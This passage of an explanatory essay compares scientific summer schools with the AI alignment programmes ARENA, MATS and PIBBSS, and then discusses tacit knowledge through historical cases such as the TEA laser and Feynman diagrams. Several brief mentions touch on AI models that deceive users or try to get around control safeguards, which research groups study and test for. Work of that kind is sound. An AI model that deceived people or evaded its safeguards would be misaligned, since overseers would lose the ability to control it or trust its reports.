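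Teams often shrink or stop once their members return to other duties. The 2019 list at Santa Fe has a section called "The Parking Lot" for shelved ideas, such as a network study of rivers. Santa Fe Institute's *Introduction to Projects* (2019) describes a team of four that lost a member after an earlier school. The other three met online about every two weeks and had a ten-page paper accepted for a conference. These teams usually have no supervisor waiting for the result, whereas participants in an AI alignment programme may have a mentor who is.

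The organisers do not regard an abandoned project as a failure. Their briefing said of the final presentations, "We don’t really care if you have results or not", and in 2023 they told participants to focus on the process. This suits people trying an unfamiliar subject, who might otherwise choose a safe project. The school does require a short report in the autumn before it issues a certificate, which gives teams a reason to meet a few more times.

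Most participants also return to their old departments, where colleagues may have little interest in what they learned. The Santa Fe Institute acknowledges that many people who study complex systems work in relative isolation within one discipline, and offers the school's network of contacts as a remedy. The Telluride organisers chose some participants because they could influence neuromorphic engineering at their own institutions, and wanted them to spread the subject there.

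Some participants change direction. According to the 1998 report from Santa Fe, the organisers regularly polled former students, and the school seemed to have been instrumental in many students' choice of research. The report gives no numbers and was written for a funder. Many former students may have applied because they were already looking for a new subject.

Three or four weeks of varied lectures and one project also leave little time to master a method. Most people who took Telluride's three-day chip-design tutorial in 1997 found it too short to become proficient, though they said they had learned enough to continue studying alone. The organisers decided to keep offering basic tutorials despite the work involved. The Santa Fe Institute intends its *Complex Systems Summer School* to be broad and tells applicants that it does not expect them to master every topic. The institute also offers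 a two-week workshop where ten doctoral students in the social sciences learn to model systems in their own area of research. The workshop suits social scientists who already know what to study, while the summer school is better for people still looking for a question.

### The schools in 2025 and 2026

The Santa Fe school still ran for four weeks in 2025, from 8 June to 4 July, according to UC Santa Cruz's *2025 SFI Education programs for graduate students*. In 2026 it ran for just over three weeks, from 9 June to 1 July. The school takes about 50 people from any discipline, including the humanities and arts, and many arrive without much mathematical training. In 2026 the Santa Fe Institute charged academics $4,500, including meals and accommodation, and charged people from companies $6,000. Teams now form during the first few days and can keep working online after the school ends. Their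 final reports are due in early November.

Telluride still lasts three weeks. The 2025 workshop ran from 29 June to 19 July, and the Neurocognitive Computing Lab (2025) at the University of Waterloo announced two of the workshop's themes. One group would try to make large AI models more efficient and better at reasoning using ideas from the brain, and the other would work on perception and control in robots. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026) lists Telluride as the longest of three regular training events in the field, the shortest of which lasts a day.

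The workshop now chooses participants by theme, and each theme has its own project teams. It began offering online access in 2020, which raised the number of people it reached from about 100 a year to about 1,000. People who follow online can hear the lectures but have less chance to work on the robots and chips.

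## MATS, ARENA and PIBBSS in AI alignment

ARENA, MATS and PIBBSS, three AI alignment programmes founded since 2021, are meant mainly for people who will stay in the new field, whereas most people who attended the Santa Fe and Telluride schools went back to their old departments.

Some alignment researchers study interpretability, or how a trained model produces its answers internally. Others write evaluations that test whether a model will deceive its users or help with something dangerous. Control researchers design safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get around them, and theorists work on the mathematics of goals and trust.

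AI alignment is a young field in which few people have a degree, so it has to recruit from other disciplines. MATS regards the shortage of trained people as a bottleneck for the whole field. Some of alignment's questions also resemble ones that other disciplines have studied for longer. Neuroscientists, for example, already know how hard it is to work out what a network of cells is doing from recordings of its activity.

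| Programme | Format | Length | Latest selection figures | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Taught exercises, then a short project | Five weeks, the first optional | 571 applicants, about 35 offers (summer 2026) | Housing and meals |
| MATS | Research under a mentor | 10 to 12 weeks, then 6 to 12 months more for most fellows | About 2,200 applicants, about 120 offers (summer 2026) | $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel |
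| PIBBSS | Research that links the fellow's old field to AI safety | About three months | About 20 places (winter 2026–27) | $3,000 a month, housing, workday meals and a return flight |

### Five weeks at ARENA

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) grew out of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, ran in 2022. The second ARENA course, in 2023, lasted six weeks. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023), in *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, announced a four-week third course to prepare people for full-time work as research engineers. The course now lasts five weeks and is held at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several safety organisations share.

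ARENA received 571 applications for its summer 2026 course, up from about 370 for its January course. Applicants took a coding test and then an interview. Selectors looked for skill in Python, the usual programming language of AI research, and for signs that applicants would work on safety rather than on AI in general. ARENA's report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The higher figure, an acceptance rate of about 6%, fits better because 27 people attended and eight could not. One person left partway through, and 26 finished.

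| Week | Subject | What participants do | Average self-rating before and after, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neural networks (optional) | Program simple networks and the method that trains them | 5.7, then 8.0 |
| 1 | Transformers and interpretability | Build a small transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, and trace how it computes | 3.7, then 6.3 |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning | Train programs by rewarding them, and use human ratings to train a language model | 3.0, then 6.0 |
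| 3 | Evaluations | Write tests for language models, build AI agents and study ways to control them | 3.7, then 7.3 |
| 4 | Capstone project | Carry out a week's research, with careers talks and advice from former participants | |

These ratings are participants' own estimates of their skill. Week 1 was the most popular, but several people found it too fast, and some got through only about half of the material. The exercises in week 3 were less polished and gave less immediate feedback. Participants thought they could have learned that week's content on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning.

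The day begins with a lecture. Participants then do the exercises in pairs, working on the same code so that each can question what the other is doing. A pair that gets stuck can call a teaching assistant through a button in the office chat program. Participants eat lunch and dinner with the other researchers in the building, and on some evenings a visitor from an AI company or a safety organisation gives a talk. Before leaving, participants fill in a two-minute form about their day, which an algorithm uses to pair people who work well together.

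Many people called pair programming the most valuable part of the course, but it also divided opinion more than any other part. About ten of the 26 criticised the lectures, mostly for being rushed, and a similar number praised them.

### Finding an induction head

One topic in week 1 is the induction head, a part of a transformer that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each position, components called attention heads draw information from the tokens so far. Each head gives every one of those tokens a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

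Suppose the text is "cat blue seven run cat blue". An induction head at the second "blue" looks back to "seven", the token that followed "blue" the first time, and the model predicts "seven". To find such a head in a small transformer:

1. Generate 50 random tokens and repeat them in the same order, to make a sequence of 100. The model cannot have memorised a random sequence, so it can predict the second copy only by looking back at the first.
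2. Run the model and check its predictions. In the first copy it can only guess. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, the right one gets a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000. In the second copy a model with an induction head should do far better, except on the first token, because nothing has yet shown that the sequence is repeating.
3. Score every head. For a token at position *i* in the second copy, the earlier occurrence is at *i* − 50 and the token after that is at *i* − 49. Average the weight that the head gives to position *i* − 49, for every *i* from 51 to 100. An induction head scores close to 1. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014.
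4. Switch off the highest-scoring head and run the model again. If its predictions for the second copy get much worse, the model was relying on that head.

The induction head needs two transformer layers to find the right token. In the first layer, another head adds to each position a record of the token before it, so "seven" now carries the information "came after blue". In the second layer, the induction head at the later "blue" uses that record to find "seven" and raises its probability. A transformer with one layer can't do this, because the record does not exist yet when its heads compute which positions to read from.

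The exercise takes hours instead of months and needs little more than an ordinary computer, yet it includes most of the steps of interpretability research. Participants design an input that rules out other explanations, measure something inside the model, and then change the model to test their conclusion.

### A fellow's route through MATS

MATS began in the winter of 2021–22 as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme. It works mainly from offices in Berkeley and London and has grown quickly. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from independent research groups and from the British government's AI Security Institute.

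Applications to start MATS in January 2027 closed on 6 September 2026. As MATS describes the process, the first stage takes a few hours and includes two long written answers and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants for experimental work who pass this stage then take one or two tests of programming and research judgement. Next they choose "streams", each of which has one or more mentors and a common research agenda. Mentors interview the applicants who interest them, often set a further test, and rank them. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to make offers in November.

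Some fellows know their project when they arrive, but others choose it during the programme. In the largest stream in summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere presented ideas at an opening session. Fellows had about a week to try out projects before submitting their preferences. In the second week each fellow got a project, usually with the person who proposed it as the main mentor.

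From then on, the fellow works on the project for about 40 hours a week, including at least one hour with the mentor. Some teams also meet every day without the mentor. A research manager employed by MATS sees most fellows weekly to keep the project moving and sort out problems the mentor has no time for. Fellows write a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

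About three in four fellows then stay for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. MATS decides who may stay based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. The extension gives many fellows time to finish a paper and look for a job. One former fellow left a doctorate unfinished to join a team at Anthropic that builds deliberately misaligned models to study them. Another went back to a doctoral programme in London and tried to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis.

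### PIBBSS and a biomedical researcher

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) ran its first fellowship in 2022. It set out to study what natural and artificial intelligence have in common. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship has kept its old name. PrincInt also offers two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto.

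MATS fellows usually join a mentor's existing research agenda, while PIBBSS looks for a project where the fellow's previous discipline may be useful. PIBBSS recruits mostly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, from fields including evolutionary biology, physics, linguistics and philosophy. Applicants do not need a project idea. During several rounds of interviews, they develop a proposal with the staff and find a mentor who suits it. The summer 2026 fellowship was in London, and the next one runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

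PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship lists twelve fellows, including a mathematics professor from Toronto and a journalist who wanted to write about AI safety. Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder is a simple network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a short list of "features", each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text or the name of a city.

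Studying the features one at a time is convenient but can mislead if they do not switch on independently. Clarke measured how often pairs of features were active together. If two unrelated features are each active on 1% of tokens, both will be active on 0.01%. If the true figure were 0.5%, fifty times as high, the two would almost certainly be connected. Clarke found a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most pairs seldom coincided but a small number did so very often. A researcher who looked at just one feature in such a pair could miss part of what the model was representing. Biologists face a similar problem with genes, many of which work in groups.

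Clarke was already trained in handling data and designing experiments, and he found a question in interpretability that was small enough for one summer. Others found it harder to combine their training with a new field, and PIBBSS concluded that fellows needed more technical help with experiments and more support after the programme ended.

Iliad, a research organisation that works with PrincInt, separates teaching from research. Its *Announcement* describes an intensive course in London and a three-month mentored fellowship, and people may apply for either or both. A newcomer who takes the course first can learn the theory before a mentor expects results.

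### How open are the programmes to outsiders?

ARENA's participants in summer 2026 included people trained in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one. Eight of the 26 already worked in AI safety or had come from another fellowship in it, so at most 18 (69%) were new to the field. The number from outside machine learning is harder to establish because ARENA doesn't separate doctoral students by subject. The January group of about thirty people included seven software engineers and only three AI safety researchers.

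ARENA says plainly that it is not an entry-level programme, and it advertises mainly where people interested in AI safety will see it. MATS says that a background in machine learning helps but is not necessary. Its scoring of applicants for experimental work nevertheless puts outsiders at a disadvantage, according to an unsigned analysis of its selection data, MATS (2026). In summer 2026 about 2,200 people applied, about 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers. A combined score decided who reached the last stage:

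score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical mark, other software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The selectors also multiplied the research skills mark by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it was distant.

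Suppose a biologist gets 9 out of 10 for research, 3 for machine learning, 5 for software, 7 for mathematics and 8 for soft skills. Without the multiplier, the biologist's overall score is 7.2, the same as that of a machine learning graduate with 8 for machine learning and 7 for everything else. If the selectors class the biologist's research as distant, the biologist's score drops to 5.4 and the graduate's stays the same. The biologist might do better in a different track, such as biosecurity.

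Some preference for relevant experience is reasonable in a programme that expects a research result within three months, but the scores are less informative than their precision suggests. In three earlier intakes, the whole application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. A standard coding test predicted admission well but barely predicted those ratings. This does not show that programming skill is unimportant, because only admitted applicants were rated, and most had presumably passed the test comfortably.

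References from AI safety organisations counted for more than any other kind, and a newcomer is unlikely to have one. Even so, most fellows don't seem to move from one programme to the next. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 80 of 647 people (12%) across nine fellowships had previously done another, including 33 of the 218 (15%) at MATS. It covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and they may leave out less prestigious ones.

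People with jobs or families may not be able to move to London or Berkeley. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week, part-time alternative that lets participants keep working or studying.

### Jobs, papers and new organisations

Nearly all the figures on what participants do next come from the programmes themselves. The fullest account is MATS's 2024 survey of people from its first four programmes.

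| Group | Who replied | What they were doing |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | 72 people, or 46% | 49% in alignment jobs or internships, 29% independent alignment researchers |
| MATS, extension fellows of spring 2024 | Not stated | 61% full-time in AI safety within five months, 17% without a job |
| MATS, everyone who finished before 2026 | Not stated | 75% in AI safety or security |
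| ARENA, summer 2026 | All 26 who finished | 6 with a job in AI safety, 6 in a hiring process, 13 applying or planning to, 1 with other plans |

The survey's first two categories add up to 78%. If none of the people who didn't reply worked in alignment, the true share would be 36%. The true share is probably in between, since people with a good job to report are more likely to answer. Independent research also ranges from a well-funded project to a period between jobs.

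In the same survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field discusses its work. MATS now credits its 631 alumni with more than 215 publications and over 17,000 citations. Some of the twelve PIBBSS fellows of 2024 were preparing papers. Six of the eight mentors who rated their fellow's results gave them at least 7 out of 10, and one mentor praised "a 70th percentile paper" in interpretability.

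Former MATS fellows have started more than 30 organisations and projects, including Timaeus, which uses a branch of statistics to study how neural networks learn, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Founders can create jobs for later newcomers, so they may prove more important than the same number of fellows in ordinary careers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research now gives careers advice to ARENA's participants.

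ARENA's report calls the program's career results exceptional, but all six people with jobs had received their offers before the course began. Only two of the six hiring processes came about because of the course or the office, and their outcomes were not yet known when the report was written.

In a 2025 survey of 123 former fellows, MATS asked how the programme had helped them. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). According to the survey analysis, connections and credentials came ahead of skills, but these counts do not support that. The analysis also includes the caveat that participation was voluntary and that successful fellows were more likely to respond.

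MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year, but its job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026) describes MATS's understanding of its own effect as "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst's task is to find out how much value one more fellow or mentor adds.

### Teaching people to program when AI writes the code

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in AI safety. Some teams at leading AI companies reported that their way of working had completely changed within three years, and that AI agents now wrote entire features of a program. Experienced engineers got much more out of the agents because they noticed when the code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted bad code that somebody had to rewrite later. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people to run experiments within two to five years, and to place more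 value on "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth doing.

ARENA has so far changed its content more than its teaching methods. Its newer material covers how to test and control AI agents, and participants build an agent in week 3. But in summer 2026 they still spent much of their time writing neural networks from scratch. When ARENA asked what it should add, working with coding agents was one of the most common requests.

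The induction head exercise suggests why some of the old approach is worth keeping. If an agent writes the code and measures attention to position *i* − 50 instead of *i* − 49, it will find heads that attend to the earlier copy of the same token. Some transformers do contain such heads, so the result may look plausible. Someone who has worked through the exercise by hand has a good chance of spotting the mistake, while someone who has only read the agent's summary probably won't. Once participants understand an experiment, though, an agent could let them run ten variations in an afternoon, and checking that much work quickly is a skill in itself.

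At MATS, the effect is mainly on selection and budgets. Applicants for experimental work now take a research taste test as well as a programming test. They may not use language models to write their applications unless a particular test allows it. In summer 2026, MATS used a language model for the first screening of applications and gave each fellow a computing budget of $12,000. For winter 2027, it offers up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, which will pay for larger experiments and presumably more work by AI agents.

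The people MATS interviewed still wanted newcomers to have the kind of grounding that a machine learning course provides, as well as experience with large codebases that many people maintain. A fellow who writes a few hundred lines of code for one project gets little of that experience. The interviewees suggested giving fellows access to a large shared codebase, where they could propose changes and have other people review them.

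### Too few mentors and too few jobs

By 2023 some critics thought programmes like these were expanding the field too fast. MATS summarised three of their complaints and called them real and important concerns. The critics said the programmes were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, supplying people to companies that make AI more powerful, and lowering the quality of debate by bringing in too many naive or deferential newcomers.

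The 2025 interviews found that many organisations had money to hire but too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones, which partly explains the shortage of jobs. These organisations therefore chose people who needed almost no supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues who had worked with a candidate. This makes a fellowship valuable, because a mentor can vouch for the fellow, but it leaves everyone else further behind. Some employers thought that even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance.

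MATS limits its intake to the mentors it can find. It has generally refused to take fellows without a mentor, because it considers an experienced researcher's knowledge essential for training a new one. The supply of mentors has improved. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 took part, with an average of 1.7 fellows per mentor. A year later the average was 1.2. Former fellows said that the least helpful mentors were generally those with very little time or little experience of mentoring.

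The evidence on jobs is mixed. MATS reports that a third of the fellows on its spring 2024 extension were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate and only 6% were working at technical safety organisations. These percentages are consistent with a group of about 18, so each 6% may be one person. Most of the fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded. One respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to live on. MATS now has a track for people who want to found organisations, which could eventually create more jobs, but new organisations also need experienced staff.

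On the quality of debate, *AI safety undervalues founders* points out that the leading AI companies doubled or tripled in size every year without seeming to worry about dilution. This shows that holding back has a downside, but not that a small research field could grow as fast without lowering its standards, since the companies have far more money and many more experienced people to train recruits.

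### Graduates who make AI more powerful

Most of what ARENA teaches is useful to anyone who builds AI. An engineer who can train a language model from human ratings can use that skill to make a product safer or to make it sell better. Several of the companies that provide mentors for MATS are also competing to build the most capable models.

At interview, ARENA tries to choose people who seem likely to work on safety. In the 2024 MATS survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, meaning research to make AI more powerful. Two more gave the same answer after MATS had closed its count. Two of the three were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a language model. The third was at a start-up incubator for businesses intended to improve safety. By a rough estimate from the LinkedIn data, about 30 fellows (4.5%) worked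 at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

These shares are small, but both counts treat a job on a safety team at Anthropic or OpenAI as safety work. Someone who thinks such teams mainly help the companies release stronger models sooner would get a much higher figure.

Supporters of the programmes also argue that graduates add proportionally more to safety research than to capabilities research because fewer people work on safety. Suppose that 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, and that of 100 graduates, 90 go into safety and ten into capabilities. Safety research then gains 9% more people and capabilities research 0.1%. The argument is weaker if one talented engineer at a leading company can speed up AI progress by more than several safety researchers can make up for. It also assumes that safety research does not speed up AI, but a method that makes a model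 follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers.

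## Tacit knowledge and learning methods by practice

ARENA's participants and the yeast students at Cold Spring Harbor both learned methods by using them with someone experienced nearby. Such courses cost far more than a manual, and the usual justification is that a manual leaves out the experts' tacit knowledge. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, who himself moved from physical chemistry to philosophy.

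### Polanyi on knowing and telling

A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how. Part of the explanation is that a rider who leans at an angle *θ* while moving at speed *v* must steer round a curve of radius *v*² ÷ (*g* tan *θ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5°, the radius is about 29 metres. A beginner who has started to fall has no time to use this formula.

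Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argued that the difficulty is more fundamental than speed. Skilled people attend to the whole performance and merely rely on its parts. A batsman will miss the ball if he looks at his bat. An expert writing instructions similarly has to look at details they normally use without noticing. Careful study of a skilled person's movements can identify some of these details, which helps in training, but a learner who has practised each movement separately still has to discover how to combine them.

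Polanyi thought recognising things works in much the same way. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students can't use the lists until they have practised on patients. Biologists then knew 800,000 species of insects, and a specialist needs many years of practice to classify new specimens.

Polanyi argued that teachers can pass on skills they cannot fully state, because pupils figure out for themselves what instructions always leave out. If a teacher points at a healthy cell under the microscope, the student still has to work out which features make it look healthy.

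This explains why learners have to practise, but not why they need an expert beside them, since many children learn to ride a bicycle with little help.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins recalls that he was interested in how know-how passes between groups of scientists, and had never heard of tacit knowledge until a referee told him he was writing about it. He later concluded that his early work had mixed up three kinds of tacit knowledge.

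| Kind | Why it stays unstated | Example | Could somebody write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | The expert keeps it secret, or does not realise that the learner needs it | How close together two parts of a machine must be | Yes, a piece at a time |
| Somatic | The body learns it through practice | Balancing on a bicycle | In principle, though a human learner would still have to practise |
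| Collective | People learn it by living in a community | Judging whether a loaf is good enough | Not as far as anyone can foresee |

Most skills involve all three. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but a person still has to judge how far a loaf may fall short of perfect. A scientist makes a similar judgement when deciding whether a result will convince colleagues.

Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, rejects the idea of collective tacit knowledge and argues that a social account of how people understand each other can replace it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks relational knowledge deserves more attention than Collins gives it. Lynch's point is more useful for summer courses, because an expert can pass on much relational knowledge in an afternoon.

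### Copying the TEA laser

A carbon dioxide laser passes electricity through gas, which then amplifies infrared light. Raising the gas pressure gives a more powerful beam, but the current tends to collapse into a spark-like arc instead of spreading evenly. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory solved this with electrical pulses too short for an arc to form. It also sent the current across the beam instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. The laboratory announced its transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser in early 1970. Copies cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

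Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser in the summer of 1971, and later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and staff exchanges with a group whose laser worked. Scientists twice tried and failed to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser.

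In an interview with Physics Today, Collins described one detail missing from a laser's circuit diagram. The laser's pulse comes from a large, heavy capacitor. People who worked from the diagram naturally stood it on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long. Long wires have higher inductance, which slows changes in the current. Those who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

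A rough calculation shows why this mattered. The current takes about (π/2) × √(*LC*) to reach its peak, where *L* is the inductance and *C* the capacitance. A metre of wire has an inductance of about 1 microhenry, so with a 0.02-microfarad capacitor the current peaks after about 0.22 microseconds. With ten centimetres of wire it peaks after 0.07 microseconds, which leaves much less time for an arc to form.

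In another case the instructions were too precise. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to match them accurately. A British group spent perhaps six months and £2,000 trying to machine this shape and found it impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

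Competition caused some of the difficulty. Scientists admitted that they published enough to prove they had built the laser but not enough for anyone to copy it. Some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing else. Collins now says that much of the know-how was relational. His study therefore shows that the papers available in 1971 were inadequate, but not that adequate ones were impossible to write.

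### Measuring a sapphire crystal

In the 1990s, physicists trying to make better mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors wanted a material that keeps vibrating for a long time, which they measure by its quality factor, *Q*. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire. At 40,000 vibrations per second, a vibration in such a crystal takes about 53 minutes to fade to 37% of its original size. Until 1999, the highest value measured outside Moscow was about 5 × 10⁷, which corresponds to less than seven minutes, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

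*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a Glasgow University group's attempts to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality factor (Q) of sapphire. Members of the group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q, but the Glasgow group came to believe the Russian result after seeing how carefully the Russians worked.

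The group needed that confidence. It spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging a crystal the visitor had left behind, and measured only 2 × 10⁷. The visitor then checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. In June 1999 he came back with another crystal, and after about 90 hours of work in a week, they measured more than 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow group soon repeated the result at Stanford University with no Russian present.

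The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and friction between the two drains its energy and makes the reading too low. A book by the Russians said that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important, but words could not easily convey how much to use. With too much grease the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. The visitor greased the thread with lard, or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some of the Glasgow physicists had skin too dry for this. The book also contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. The length was deliberate, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing for a simplified diagram.

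The group said it mainly learned patience. It had been accepting a value when several runs in one morning agreed, while the visitor would keep making tiny adjustments for days. He also pumped less air out of the chamber for trial runs, which halved the wait of about two and a half hours.

These visits settled the question for Glasgow, but it was also possible to succeed without contact with Moscow. In July 1999, an Australian group gave a brief report of its own confirmation, which it had obtained using tungsten wire.

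### Feynman diagrams

Even in theoretical physics, where the methods are already on paper, reading may not be enough to learn them. In the summer of 1947, Enrico Fermi could not reproduce one of Hans Bethe's calculations from Bethe's paper until the two had talked, although both were experts and had worked together during the war.

A year later Richard Feynman showed a private meeting of 28 theorists a new way to calculate how electrons interact. Electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light. Physicists add up the contributions from exchanging one photon, two photons and so on. Each extra photon multiplies a contribution by about 1/137 but also increases the number of terms. Two electrons can exchange two photons in nine ways. Feynman drew a diagram for each and translated its lines and junctions into a formula. A student who had attempted the two-photon calculation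 without diagrams in the 1930s ended up with hundreds of terms.

When Feynman presented his diagrams, nobody at the meeting seemed able to follow him. Freeman Dyson, who had talked with him at length, worked out step-by-step rules for using them and published the rules in 1949. David Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* traces who went on to use the diagrams. In the autumn of 1948, Dyson taught the method to eleven other young theorists who shared his office at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They soon took jobs around the country and taught their own students. These theorists and the people they trained wrote more than four-fifths of the articles that used the diagrams in the main American physics journal between 1949 and 1954. Most of the 114 authors had learned from Dyson or someone he had taught, and all but two of the others had dealt directly with Feynman.

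Departments with no link to this group did not use the diagrams, even years after the rules were published. One of Dyson's former colleagues advised a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania to choose another topic or leave, because nobody there could teach him the method.

Kaiser's figures do not prove that the others were unable to learn from the articles, because physicists outside the network may also have had less reason to try, with nobody nearby who worked on suitable problems. A few theorists in the Soviet Union did learn the diagrams from print alone. They could carry out one kind of calculation but did not pick up the more inventive uses that were spreading by word of mouth. Those uses mattered because more than half of the American articles applied the diagrams to nuclear particles. The forces between these particles are so strong that later terms in the calculation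 grow instead of shrinking, so Dyson's method did not work and physicists had to find other uses for the diagrams.

### What an expert can pass on in a few weeks

An expert helps most immediately by correcting mistakes. Suppose an experiment depends on five details, each with two options, and works only if a newcomer gets all five right. If a failure gives no clue to which choices were wrong, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations to try, and finding the right one takes 16 or 17 attempts on average. An instructor who notices three of the mistakes leaves only four combinations, which take two or three attempts on average. Real experiments give more clues, but they usually have more than five details. A course of a few weeks gives instructors enough time to help in this way with several techniques.

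Newcomers also need to know how often experts fail. Someone working alone cannot tell whether a bad week is normal or means that they are clumsy or the method is useless. One scientist whom Collins interviewed said that laboratories seldom demonstrated their large lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five. The Glasgow physicists learned how persistent they had to be by spending about two weeks with their visitor. A summer course can teach this too, unless the instructors choose only experiments that are almost certain to work.

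A student can soon learn how many plaques to count, or how much grease on a thread looks right. Learning to judge whether a strange result deserves a month's work takes longer, because it depends on having seen many strange results and what became of them. Students can acquire this judgement for a handful of experiments in three weeks, but Polanyi's insect specialists needed years to acquire it for a whole subject.

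Choosing a good problem is probably the slowest skill to learn, because feedback takes so long. A student learning to move yeast spores can see within minutes whether a spore has moved, but a researcher may need a year to find out whether a question has an answer, and longer to find out whether other scientists care about it. Five years in a laboratory might therefore provide only five such lessons. Course instructors can tell newcomers which problems they currently think are promising, as Max Delbrück did by ending his first phage course with the subject of his own research. That is enough for a first project, but newcomers will need to choose the next one without the instructors' advice.

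### Methods that spread without contact

Many people, including Maurice Wilkes and readers of *Molecular Cloning*, have learned methods without an expert beside them, though most already had the basic skills.

Even for the TEA laser, the written instructions soon improved. Collins mentions an unusually detailed article that included scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and directions for making a special cutting tool. Before following it, an American laboratory telephoned the authors to check whether the measurements had to be so exact. After the call, it changed the material of the electrodes and paid somebody else to make them. Two Canadian firms had also begun to manufacture the laser, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own, so it no longer needed to know construction details such as where to put the capacitor.

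Packaged tools have also changed theoretical and computational work. By the early 2000s, a program on an ordinary desktop computer could draw and evaluate a thousand simple Feynman diagrams in about five minutes. In AI research, newcomers can download a working model and compare its output with their own, number by number. Laboratory work is harder to share in this way. A video can show how a greased thread should look, but it gives no feedback to a viewer who has used too much grease.

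Some know-how becomes explicit because scientists come to understand it. Collins proposed a simple way to speed this up. Papers could state how hard an experiment was, for instance that the first success took 165 attempts over 17 months but a new sample now takes about seven. A reader who has failed ten times could then tell whether that is normal.

Defenders of tacit knowledge can accept nearly all of this. Collins agrees that people could in principle spell out both relational and somatic knowledge. But he argues that written instructions always rely on abilities the reader already has, and that research keeps producing experiments nobody fully understands yet. By the time a good manual exists, leading researchers have often moved on. Contact with experts is therefore most valuable to newcomers who lack the basic skills a manual assumes, and to anyone learning a method that is still changing.

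### Do AI assistants narrow the gap?

Unlike a manual, an AI model can answer a beginner's questions at any hour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 one OpenAI model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving problems in their own specialties. It was unclear whether this would help a beginner with lab work.

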